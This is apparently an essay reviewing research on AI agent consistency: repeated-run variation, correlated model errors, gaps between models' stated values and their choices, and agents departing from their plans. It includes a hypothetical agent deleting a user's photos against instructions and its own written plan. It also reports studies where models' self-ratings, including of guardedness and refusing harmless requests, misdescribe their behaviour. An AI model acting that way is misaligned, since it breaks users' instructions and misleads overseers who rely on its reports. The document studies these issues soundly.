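In an October 2026 audit, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median task's score had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its five runs, while the average standard deviation for tasks that moved between pass, partial and fail was 0.350.

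Five runs are apparently too few to measure exactly how unstable an agent is. In this set of runs, 25.3% of the tasks moved between bands. When the researchers drew 50 of the same tasks at random and ran them five more times with the same set-up, 46% moved.

Newer models also got different results on repeated runs of the same task. Sediqin and colleagues examined runs on 66 command-line tasks by five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, between 27.3% and 42.4% of the tasks passed on some runs and failed on others. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its earliest run but failed at least one later attempt at 21 of them. The runs came from a public leaderboard where the agents used different scaffolds and settings, so the figures are not a fair way to rank the models.

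The best evidence for consistency comes from *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. The model passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none, which gives an outcome consistency of about 0.97. Its overall pass rate was 87.2%. If it had had that same chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 25 of the 50 in all five runs.

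Astra still took different paths through the same task. When it had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet, all five runs succeeded, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, Astra entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds. In the shortest, it filled the whole column at once and took 40 seconds.

Task length may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Astra averaged about 90 seconds and six batches of actions per task, while the professional tasks were much longer and gave an agent many more chances to act differently. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because models from the same period produced many changes on the command-line tasks.

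Average scores can hide these changes almost completely. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents operate the parts of web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs. The result changed on 17.3% of the tasks, but the gains and losses cancelled out. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, found that an agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds. Its reward on a single task, which is what a user with one urgent job would notice, varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

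In one of the most extreme cases, an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who ran each model only once could have concluded that either one was clearly better.

### Why the same task goes differently

Random sampling is the most obvious reason a language model might respond differently to the same prompt. But identical prompts often produce different text even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes the sampling.

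One reason an AI agent can behave differently in the same situation is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 is rounded to −10²⁰. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions inside the network. The resulting errors are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one the model picks. That token becomes part of the context and affects every token after it.

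*ReFold* (2026) reports running seven agent set-ups twice on 50 tasks each, at a temperature of zero. Depending on the set-up, between 5 and 18 of the 50 tasks had a different result the second time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a study by Bjarnason and colleagues that repeated 500 programming tasks and found that runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

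Users often can't set the temperature to zero, because reasoning models don't generally offer the setting. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller models at a temperature of zero, using software that gives the same output whatever the batch size. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Removing randomness therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable.

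All three models still succeeded at the same task on some attempts and failed on others. If the software gave the same output for the same input, the input must have changed. What a computer screen shows can differ between attempts in many ways. Aggarwal and colleagues built a very fast connection between Astra and its computer, and in one run the agent received a screenshot before the "Save As" window had opened. The next screenshot showed the window, although the agent had done nothing in between. With this connection, scores varied on five of the 50 tasks instead of two.

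Changes that shouldn't matter can also affect how reliably an agent completes a task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks Claude completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by less, possibly by chance, and Kimi's hardly changed.

Instructions made a bigger difference. Many requests have several reasonable readings, and an agent may choose different ones on different runs, while the program that marks the work accepts only one. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. In separate tests, they let the agent retry up to five times after a failure, with or without an explanation from a simulated user. They also gave the agent a plan based on its earlier runs.

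| Share of tasks with three successes in three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

For GPT-5, one clearer request worked slightly better than up to five unexplained retries. But the clarifications came from the marking program, and the simulated user knew when the agent had failed. An ordinary user might not know exactly what they want until they see the wrong result, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

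Plans are the third source of variation. An agent can understand a request the same way in two runs but choose different methods, one of which is more likely to fail. Advice from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi, but Claude did slightly worse with it than with clearer instructions alone. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for writing code caused this, because the model that reviewed its runs struggled to detect changes that didn't appear on the screen.

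### People on a second attempt

People also vary when they face the same situation twice. *Noise*, a 2016 Harvard Business Review article by Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors, gives some measurements. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their figures differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was 0.61.

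Fatigue may be part of the reason, but its effect is hard to isolate. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate recovered after a food break. Critics replied that the order of cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last. Fatigue may therefore explain much less of the drop than the raw figures suggest.

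A model doesn't tire over the course of a day, although errors can build up within one long run. The closest equivalent to fatigue may be a busy server, which changes batch sizes and therefore rounding errors. Nothing suggests that this makes an agent steadily worse, as fatigue might make a person.

The measurements don't show that agents are more consistent than people. Rabanser and colleagues, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, and Sediqin and colleagues tested no people. Estimating a deadline twice is also very different from filling in a spreadsheet twice. A bookkeeper who knows how to sum a column can presumably do it again tomorrow, whereas an agent that managed it today might not. A fair test would give the same people and the same agents an identical set of office jobs on several days, far enough apart for the people to forget the details.

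The evidence is better on differences between people. Kahneman and his co-authors also asked professionals at two financial firms to value the same cases, and two colleagues' figures typically differed by about half or more. Executives had expected about 10%. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models' decisions varied less than people's and tended towards the most profitable choice. Changing the wording or showing the models examples of human decisions made them more like people, but no method reproduced the full range of human behaviour. The foraging game gave a similar result for agents without personas.

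People don't vary more than agents on every task, however. In *ComponentBench*, people using web-page components took nearly the same number of actions, with a ratio of 1.05 between one person and another. When there is one obvious way to do a task, such as picking a date from a calendar, most people find it. Successful agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as the median person.

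### One error, a hundred copies

Variation between people helps when they work in groups, because their errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a model's estimates of a delivery time are three days too long on average, with a random scatter of two days around that. Averaging the estimates of 100 copies cuts the scatter to 2/√100, or 0.2 days, but the result is still three days too long on average. If 100 people each had a different bias, some too long and some too short, averaging their estimates would reduce the bias as well.

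Agreement among a hundred copies of an AI agent is weak evidence that their answer is correct, because they would agree almost as well on an error they all share.

Using several different models has limited benefit because they tend to make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compared the average errors of 15 small models on the same estimation questions. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.83, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of a few questions with extreme answers. Errors were not noticeably more similar within model families than between them. The study did not identify the cause, but mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

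*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to the vote, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. But at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote still missed many that some model got right.

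*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several large sets of questions and found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing models carefully can still reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When the two models' answers were paired and at least one was wrong, both models had given the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another.

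People share errors too. A tempting wrong answer about Colombian law might well fool a room of law students, and colleagues with the same training may think alike. The studies of correlated errors compare models only with each other, so they don't show how much better a group of people would do on the same questions. The difference between people and agents is clearest when the agents are copies of one model. A company that replaces 50 claims handlers with 50 copies of an agent removes most of the disagreement between handlers, which helps customers who want equal treatment. But if the agent misreads a clause in the policy, it could repeat the error for every customer, whereas 50 people would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

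### Deterministic, predictable or neither

Agents are not deterministic in ordinary use, although Zhang and colleagues claim they are. Companies could make them more consistent by fixing the model version, the software and everything on the screen, but few real jobs allow this because websites change, other programs open windows, and customers word the same request differently.

An agent can still be predictable without being deterministic. Astra's average time for the 50 OSWorld tasks varied by only about 2% between runs of the full set, although single tasks could take twice as long on a second attempt. A company that processes thousands of similar requests can plan its budget around such an average. The results on individual tasks were also predictable, but only because Aggarwal and colleagues had already run those tasks several times.

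With new tasks, it is harder to predict whether an agent will succeed or to tell afterwards which results are wrong. An agent could help by giving a low confidence rating to work that is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence at the end of each task and found that recent models' ratings matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' ratings did. On the general assistant tasks, however, the ratings were no better than before at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they were worse. An agent that gives every answer a 70% confidence rating and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its user still has to check every answer.

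## Stated values compared with actual choices

Besides asking an agent how confident it is in a piece of work, users ask about its general tendencies, such as whether it is cautious or puts honesty before loyalty. A company could skip a lot of testing if the answers predicted what the agent would do. But even if agents comply strictly with their policy, as the five-part model claims, the same policy can produce a cautious answer to a questionnaire and a reckless answer to a customer. Researchers have therefore compared models' stated values with their choices, using methods that psychologists developed for people.

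### What people intend and what they do

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews why people often don't do what they intend. It defines an intention as an instruction that people give themselves, such as to spend Monday morning working on a paper.

Psychologists usually measure the gap by correlating the strength of people's intentions with their later behaviour. Sheeran and Webb summarise an analysis of 422 studies in which the correlation averaged 0.53. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for, here 28%. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites lower shares of 18% to 23%. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies of exercise, or a share of about 17%.

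A simpler measure is the percentage of people who didn't act among those who intended to. It was 46% for physical activity in a meta-analysis cited in *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025). The measure is crude, since someone who planned five runs and went on four may count as a failure.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) tested whether intentions cause behaviour by pooling 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

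Experiments like these are fairly consistent with the correlations, and both suggest that intentions matter but leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Conner and Norman treat the experiments as evidence of a wider gap than the correlations suggest, but the treatments only partly shifted intentions, raising them by 0.66. If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely causal, that shift should raise behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35, which is almost exactly the increase observed.

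Sheeran and Webb list several reasons why people don't act on their intentions:

- **Forgetting.** In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds. When they had to divide their attention, 24% forgot.
- **Competing goals.** People who intended to drive safely did so less after researchers had primed them with the goal of moving fast.
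- **Weak control.** People who do badly on tests of self-control are less successful at acting on their intentions. Some experiments also suggest that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next, but psychologists dispute how large that effect is.
- **Habit.** A familiar place or time can trigger an old routine before the new intention has any influence.

Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when people's intentions stayed the same over time and 0.27 when they changed. People also achieve more of their goals when they make specific plans in advance, such as "if I get home before six, I will go for a run". *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites research that found an average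 effect of 0.65 standard deviations for such plans.

Some of the measured gap comes from poor measurement. Jekauc and colleagues point out that many studies ask about a broad intention, such as exercising regularly over the next six months, and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week. The two measures should refer to the same action, setting and period. When they don't, the link between intention and behaviour looks weaker than it is. Asking people to report their own behaviour makes the link look stronger. Intentions and people's sense of control together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 20% of the variation in objectively measured behaviour. Both problems also affect tests of language models.

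### From a questionnaire to a score

Researchers ask a model which values or principles it endorses, give it concrete cases in separate conversations, and calculate how well the two sets of answers match. The mismatch is called the stated–revealed gap. Researchers can't ask a model what it intends to do and check days later whether it did, because an ordinary model carries nothing from one conversation to the next.

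In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) ask a model, for example, whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In two separate conversations, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room and the model has to choose whether "she" or "he" spoke. If a model endorses a principle in all ten wordings of the general question but follows it in only six of ten concrete cases, the deviation is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The average deviation across many such questions was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

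Other studies rank several values at once. Suppose a model ranks five values when asked directly, and researchers then rank them again by how often the model's choices favour each one:

| Value | Stated rank | Rank in choices | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Creativity | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation for *n* values is

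ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The Spearman rank correlation in this example is 1 − (6 × 14)/(5 × 24) = 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the mismatch comes from honesty, which the model ranks first when asked but often gives up in practice.

The score means little unless the paired questions match well, and some of Gu and colleagues' pairs don't. One pair has the model say whether *people* put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, then choose a partner for "Peter". A model could correctly describe what most people do and choose differently for Peter without contradicting itself. The question about the nurse offers only "she" and "he" as answers, so a model can't avoid the stereotype by giving a neutral answer.

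### Agreement within one model

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, built a much larger test called ValueActionLens. It asks about 56 values in each pairing of 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work in India or religion in the United States. The model first rates how far it agrees with a value. In a separate task, it chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The researchers average the answers over eight wordings of each task and check whether the rating and the choice match.

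Across 7,392 pairs of answers, the seven models in the results contradicted themselves between 14% and 19% of the time. Shen and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which makes the gap look much larger. It was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, the best model, and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the worst.

The two measures differ because models agree with most values. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values and picks the opposing action for 20, with 12 values on both lists. Its answers and actions match on 84 values. The F1 score ignores the 72 values on neither list, which gives 2 × 12/(20 + 20) = 0.6. Both numbers are correct, but 84% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because two unrelated lists of 20 would produce a 68% match by chance.

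The direction of the mismatches also varied by model. In nearly all of its mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did the reverse. Several models had lower scores for African and Asian countries than for North America and Europe.

Some of the contradictions are doubtful. One model said it disagreed with "social power" at work in India, then chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and keeping people to deadlines. Many managers with no interest in power do the same. Another endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, which loyal people sometimes do. A language model wrote the actions, and people from the relevant countries judged 88% of a sample of 90 to be correct. Faulty actions could therefore account for a noticeable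 part of a 14% to 19% mismatch.

Shen and colleagues had people check the material but not take the test. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models the same two tasks. The first was a standard questionnaire that measures ten broad values, including security, benevolence and power. For the second, they turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten models and 47 Americans who passed the attention checks took part, and each American answered about 110 of the questions.

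The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The difference means little, because each correlation covers only ten values. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 would run from about −0.3 to 0.8. The people also answered only 69.4% of the repeated questions the same way both times, so random variation probably lowered their correlation. The models ran at the lowest available temperature, which limits such variation.

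Other results in the study raise doubts about what the choices measure. Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99 in the values their choices expressed, and the models' average profile matched the people's average profile just as closely. Correlations between pairs of individual people, however, ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the actions may simply have been better advice. For a person deep in debt, an action that expresses security will often be more sensible than one that expresses pleasure, whatever the adviser values. If so, the averages reflect the Reddit posts as much as the values of the people or the models.

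The mismatch doesn't seem to come from ignorance about values. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to find the action that expressed it, the models succeeded 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to act as a person who held that value.

### Differences between models

A company choosing an agent may care less about one model's internal consistency than about which model is most cautious. Such a company needs to know whether models that rate themselves as cautious behave more cautiously than models that don't.

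*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, February 2026) took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and rewrote them as statements about giving advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people should try to do so. The study turned these statements into 2,262 dilemmas with two possible actions, asked ten people which action they preferred in each, and collected 20 free-text answers per dilemma from each of 25 models.

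The comparison of self-ratings with advice used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, since a model might sensibly set its usual tendency aside when one action is clearly better. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another.

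The result on impulsiveness is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. By design, between about 30% and 70% of people chose the impulsive action in these dilemmas, so a model that chooses it 55% of the time is behaving like many people. A self-rating below 4 on a seven-point scale also doesn't contradict a rate above 50%, because the midpoints of the two scales don't necessarily correspond. The failure to predict the ranking is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the midpoints. The study recorded people's choices but not their self-ratings, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

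Human personality tests may ask models about the wrong things, which is another possible explanation for why their answers don't match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses this possibility. Contreras wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as adding unwanted disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. He then gave the models 20 everyday prompts, five times each. A panel of three language models rated all the responses for the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample.

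| Trait | Correlation of self-rating with human rating | Correlation of human rating with AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
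| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and the AI panel mostly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-ratings were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it far more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was the one partial success, but even there self-ratings hardly predicted the number of words in a response (a correlation of 0.12).

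The models rated themselves very consistently, with correlations of at least 0.965 across repeated runs. The resulting profiles were inaccurate, but someone who asked the same model the same questions every week and got nearly the same profile each time might reasonably trust it.

With only 25 models, the result for any single trait is uncertain. The 95% interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so the negative sign may be due to chance. The human ratings were also imperfect. Contreras estimates that this capped the observable correlations at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, but most of the results are far below those caps. Models were also never asked to compare themselves with other models, so two that behave identically could give themselves a 3 and a 4 because they use the scale differently.

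Using AI to check AI self-ratings could hide how weakly they match people's ratings. On responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the AI panel's ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A company that used the panel to validate the questionnaire would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, and the test did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

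### How much of the gap the test creates

Most of these tests force a choice, so a model with no preference between creativity and adaptability must still pick one, and its pick may depend on something irrelevant, such as which option came first. The resulting ranking mixes real priorities with noise, which limits how closely it can match any other measure of the model's values.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, two at a time. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In some versions, a model could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended, but the researchers excluded those neutral answers from the rankings.

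When neither the direct questions nor the dilemmas allowed neutral answers, the match between stated values and choices varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers only in the direct questions improved the match for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, although the dilemmas had not changed. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

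Both changes make sense once the neutral answers are excluded. When models could answer the direct questions neutrally, they did so 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The remaining answers came from comparisons where the model had a clear priority, and clear priorities matched its choices in the dilemmas better. Likewise, people's stable intentions predict their behaviour much better than their unstable ones. But if a model also answers "it depends" in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 of the 3,000 choices are left to rank 16 values. That leaves hardly any ranking to compare, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence that the model contradicts itself.

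The form of the test can change whether more capable models appear more consistent. When only the direct questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models had a better match between stated and revealed values (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). In the other two versions of the test, capability made no detectable difference.

No single number measures how far a model's choices depart from its values. The same model can show a correlation of 0.2 or 0.7, depending on whether one half of the test includes an extra option. The objection applies to ValueActionLens, which offers two actions, and to the Reddit questions, which offer four. It also applies to the study of dispositions, because Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one course of action. They defend this as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear answer. That is reasonable, but the results don't describe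 what models recommend when they are free to hedge.

Contreras's result is harder to explain this way. The models in his study wrote ordinary responses to ordinary prompts, with no options to choose from, and people rated the responses. The models' self-ratings still failed to predict people's ratings on four of the five traits. His study also supports the broader point that questionnaires are fragile. Two questionnaires about the same tendencies, one asking about them in general and the other using short scenarios, ranked the 25 models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −0.07).

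The objection therefore undermines most of the specific estimates of the gap between stated values and actions, but not the case against relying on questionnaires. A strong priority that a model states when it could have stayed neutral deserves more weight than one it states under pressure. None of the studies tested an agent that could use tools over many steps, and all predate the models released in the summer and autumn of 2026. In most of the studies, the "action" was another written answer about a hypothetical case, so the gap for real actions could be larger or smaller than estimated.

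### Where the two gaps come from

In people, the gap between stated values and actual choices appears after they have formed an intention. Someone decides on Sunday to run on Monday, but by Monday evening they have forgotten, a friend has invited them to dinner, or they have sat down in front of the television as usual. Reminders and if–then plans help because the person did intend to run and something got in the way.

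The gap between a model's stated values and its choices probably has a different origin. The model computes next-token probabilities separately for the questionnaire and the dilemma, and nothing carries over from one to the other, so its answers can differ without anything having gone wrong. Training could make a model describe itself as careful without making it careful with customers' requests. Contreras suggests that this happens when developers train a model to present itself as a helpful assistant. Gu and colleagues propose that each context leads the model to infer a different principle, but neither study tested its explanation.

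If separate contexts are the cause, putting the statement and the choice in the same context should narrow the gap. Gu and colleagues report that when they asked the general question and the concrete one in the same chat, the model tended to adjust its later answer to fit the earlier one, so they began a new chat for each question. Mahajan and colleagues had less success when they put a model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions before the dilemmas. The match between ranking and choices improved for a few models but worsened for many, and it worsened consistently for the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method improved the match by about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. A single relevant statement may be easy to apply, whereas with a list of 16 values the model must work out which ones a dilemma involves and how to weigh them.

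People's choices can also depart from their stated values for reasons other than forgetting. The 47 people in Huang and colleagues' experiment filled in the questionnaire just before answering the Reddit questions, so they had little time to forget their values. They may have wanted to look good on the questionnaire, or found that "security" means something different when a real marriage or job is involved. The modest correlation of 0.41 between their stated values and their answers is a better comparison for the models than the 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, because an intention to go running is far more specific than a belief that health matters.

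A company will learn little about whether an agent will protect customers' privacy by asking it how much it values privacy. The company could instead send the agent a few hundred realistic requests for customer records, including some improper ones, and count how many of the improper requests it grants. An agent's closest equivalent to a human intention is a plan it writes during a job, because the plan stays in its context while it works, but whether the agent follows the plan is a separate question.

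## Plans, explanations and reports compared with what was done

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop without deleting any photos. The agent writes a plan to move the photos to an external drive, then runs a command that deletes them. Whether the agent acted as "intended" depends on what "intended" refers to. The command broke the user's instruction and departed from the agent's written plan, but it was consistent with the network's internal state at that moment, because that state made the command probable.

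In people, an intention normally includes both a plan and the drive to act on it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions differ from desires because they constrain what a person considers afterwards. Someone who has decided to move the photos tonight doesn't reconsider the decision every few minutes. An AI agent's plan is text in its context. The text makes some later actions more probable, but an ordinary scaffold doesn't stop actions that conflict with the plan.

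The five-part model compares the agent's actions only with its internal state. Zhang and colleagues write that agents "strictly comply with policy functions", which is true whatever an agent does. If the policy gave the deletion command a 3% chance and the software drew that command, the agent complied with its policy. It would also have complied by moving the photos or opening a web browser, so the user learns nothing about the photos from knowing that the agent complied.

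### Acting against a written plan

Agents sometimes work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, play 64 games of 50 button presses each. Each button paid a random reward around its own hidden average. The instructions told the model to write out a standard strategy called upper confidence bound, calculate a score for every button and press the one with the highest score. In its usual form, the score is

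average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about. After 22 presses, a button pressed 20 times with an average reward of 0.5 scores 1.06, while a button pressed twice with an average of 0.3 scores 2.06. The strategy therefore picks the second button, to find out more about it.

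The model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was right, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, so it isn't clear what the percentages are shares of. On any reading, though, the model followed its own correct calculation no more than about a quarter of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The calculation came just before the choice in the same context, so this mismatch can't be due to separate conversations, as the one between questionnaires and dilemmas might be.

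The model's main fault was leaving buttons untried. When the software made it try every button first, it did almost as well as the strategy itself. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did badly in a different way. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that, in a three-button version of the test, this model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those. Picking a button at random would match the reasoning 33% of the time.

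Those models are old and small. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested newer ones in October 2026, in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They took 19,663 moments from agent tasks, such as searching a simulated house or applying an airline's rules. At each moment, they asked a model to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the 18 systems choose from a list without writing any reasoning, but one was the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose wrongly at 11.6% of the moments. In 85% of those cases, it answered every factual question correctly.

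That 85% is high largely because GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right at 94% of the moments. If its choices had been unrelated to whether it had the facts right, about 94% of its errors would have come with correct facts. It chose wrongly more often when it got at least one fact wrong (30% of the time) than when it got them all right (10.5%). Li and colleagues also note that the questions may not cover everything a decision requires, and that the answers don't reveal the model's internal computation.

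The artificial cases are better evidence because the facts in them fully determine the right action. Some models could answer every factual question from the task history and choose perfectly when given only the facts. When they chose directly from the history, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. A program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

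Neither experiment required an agent to keep to a plan over a long task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three open models wrote a plan for each task and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in their context. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in the stated order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

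| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan, lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Household errands in a text world (ALFWorld) | 22% | 27% |
| Recorded web pages (Mind2Web) | 28% | 45% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12% | 25% |
| Simulated websites (WebArena) | 42% | 68% |

Agents kept to long plans less often than short ones. On the simulated websites, Qwen3.6 kept to 59% of plans with four or five steps and 5% of those with more than ten. Some of this decline would occur even if agents were just as reliable late in a plan as early on. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step as planned would complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time.

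Leaving a plan can also be sensible, since a plan written before the agent opens a website may rely on a button that doesn't exist. Still, when Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the plan's structure, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household errands and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. The best method on the errands carried out several plans and kept the most promising result, so the extra attempts may explain much of the gain on the errands.

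Developers also write plans for agents. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent whose standard plan was to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Devstral-small did the steps in order but added others. Agents solved more problems with the standard plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps reduced violations. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so they must have followed plans closely enough for bad advice to affect their results.

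People also abandon plans, often because they forget them or something more attractive comes up. Forgetting is a poor explanation for what happened in the button game, because the model had just written the calculation. The right answer was in the context but didn't make the right button probable enough for the model to choose it.

### Explaining a choice

Anyone can compare a written plan with the action that follows it. An explanation is harder to check because the real cause of a choice is hidden. Psychologists get around this by introducing a cause themselves and seeing whether people mention it.

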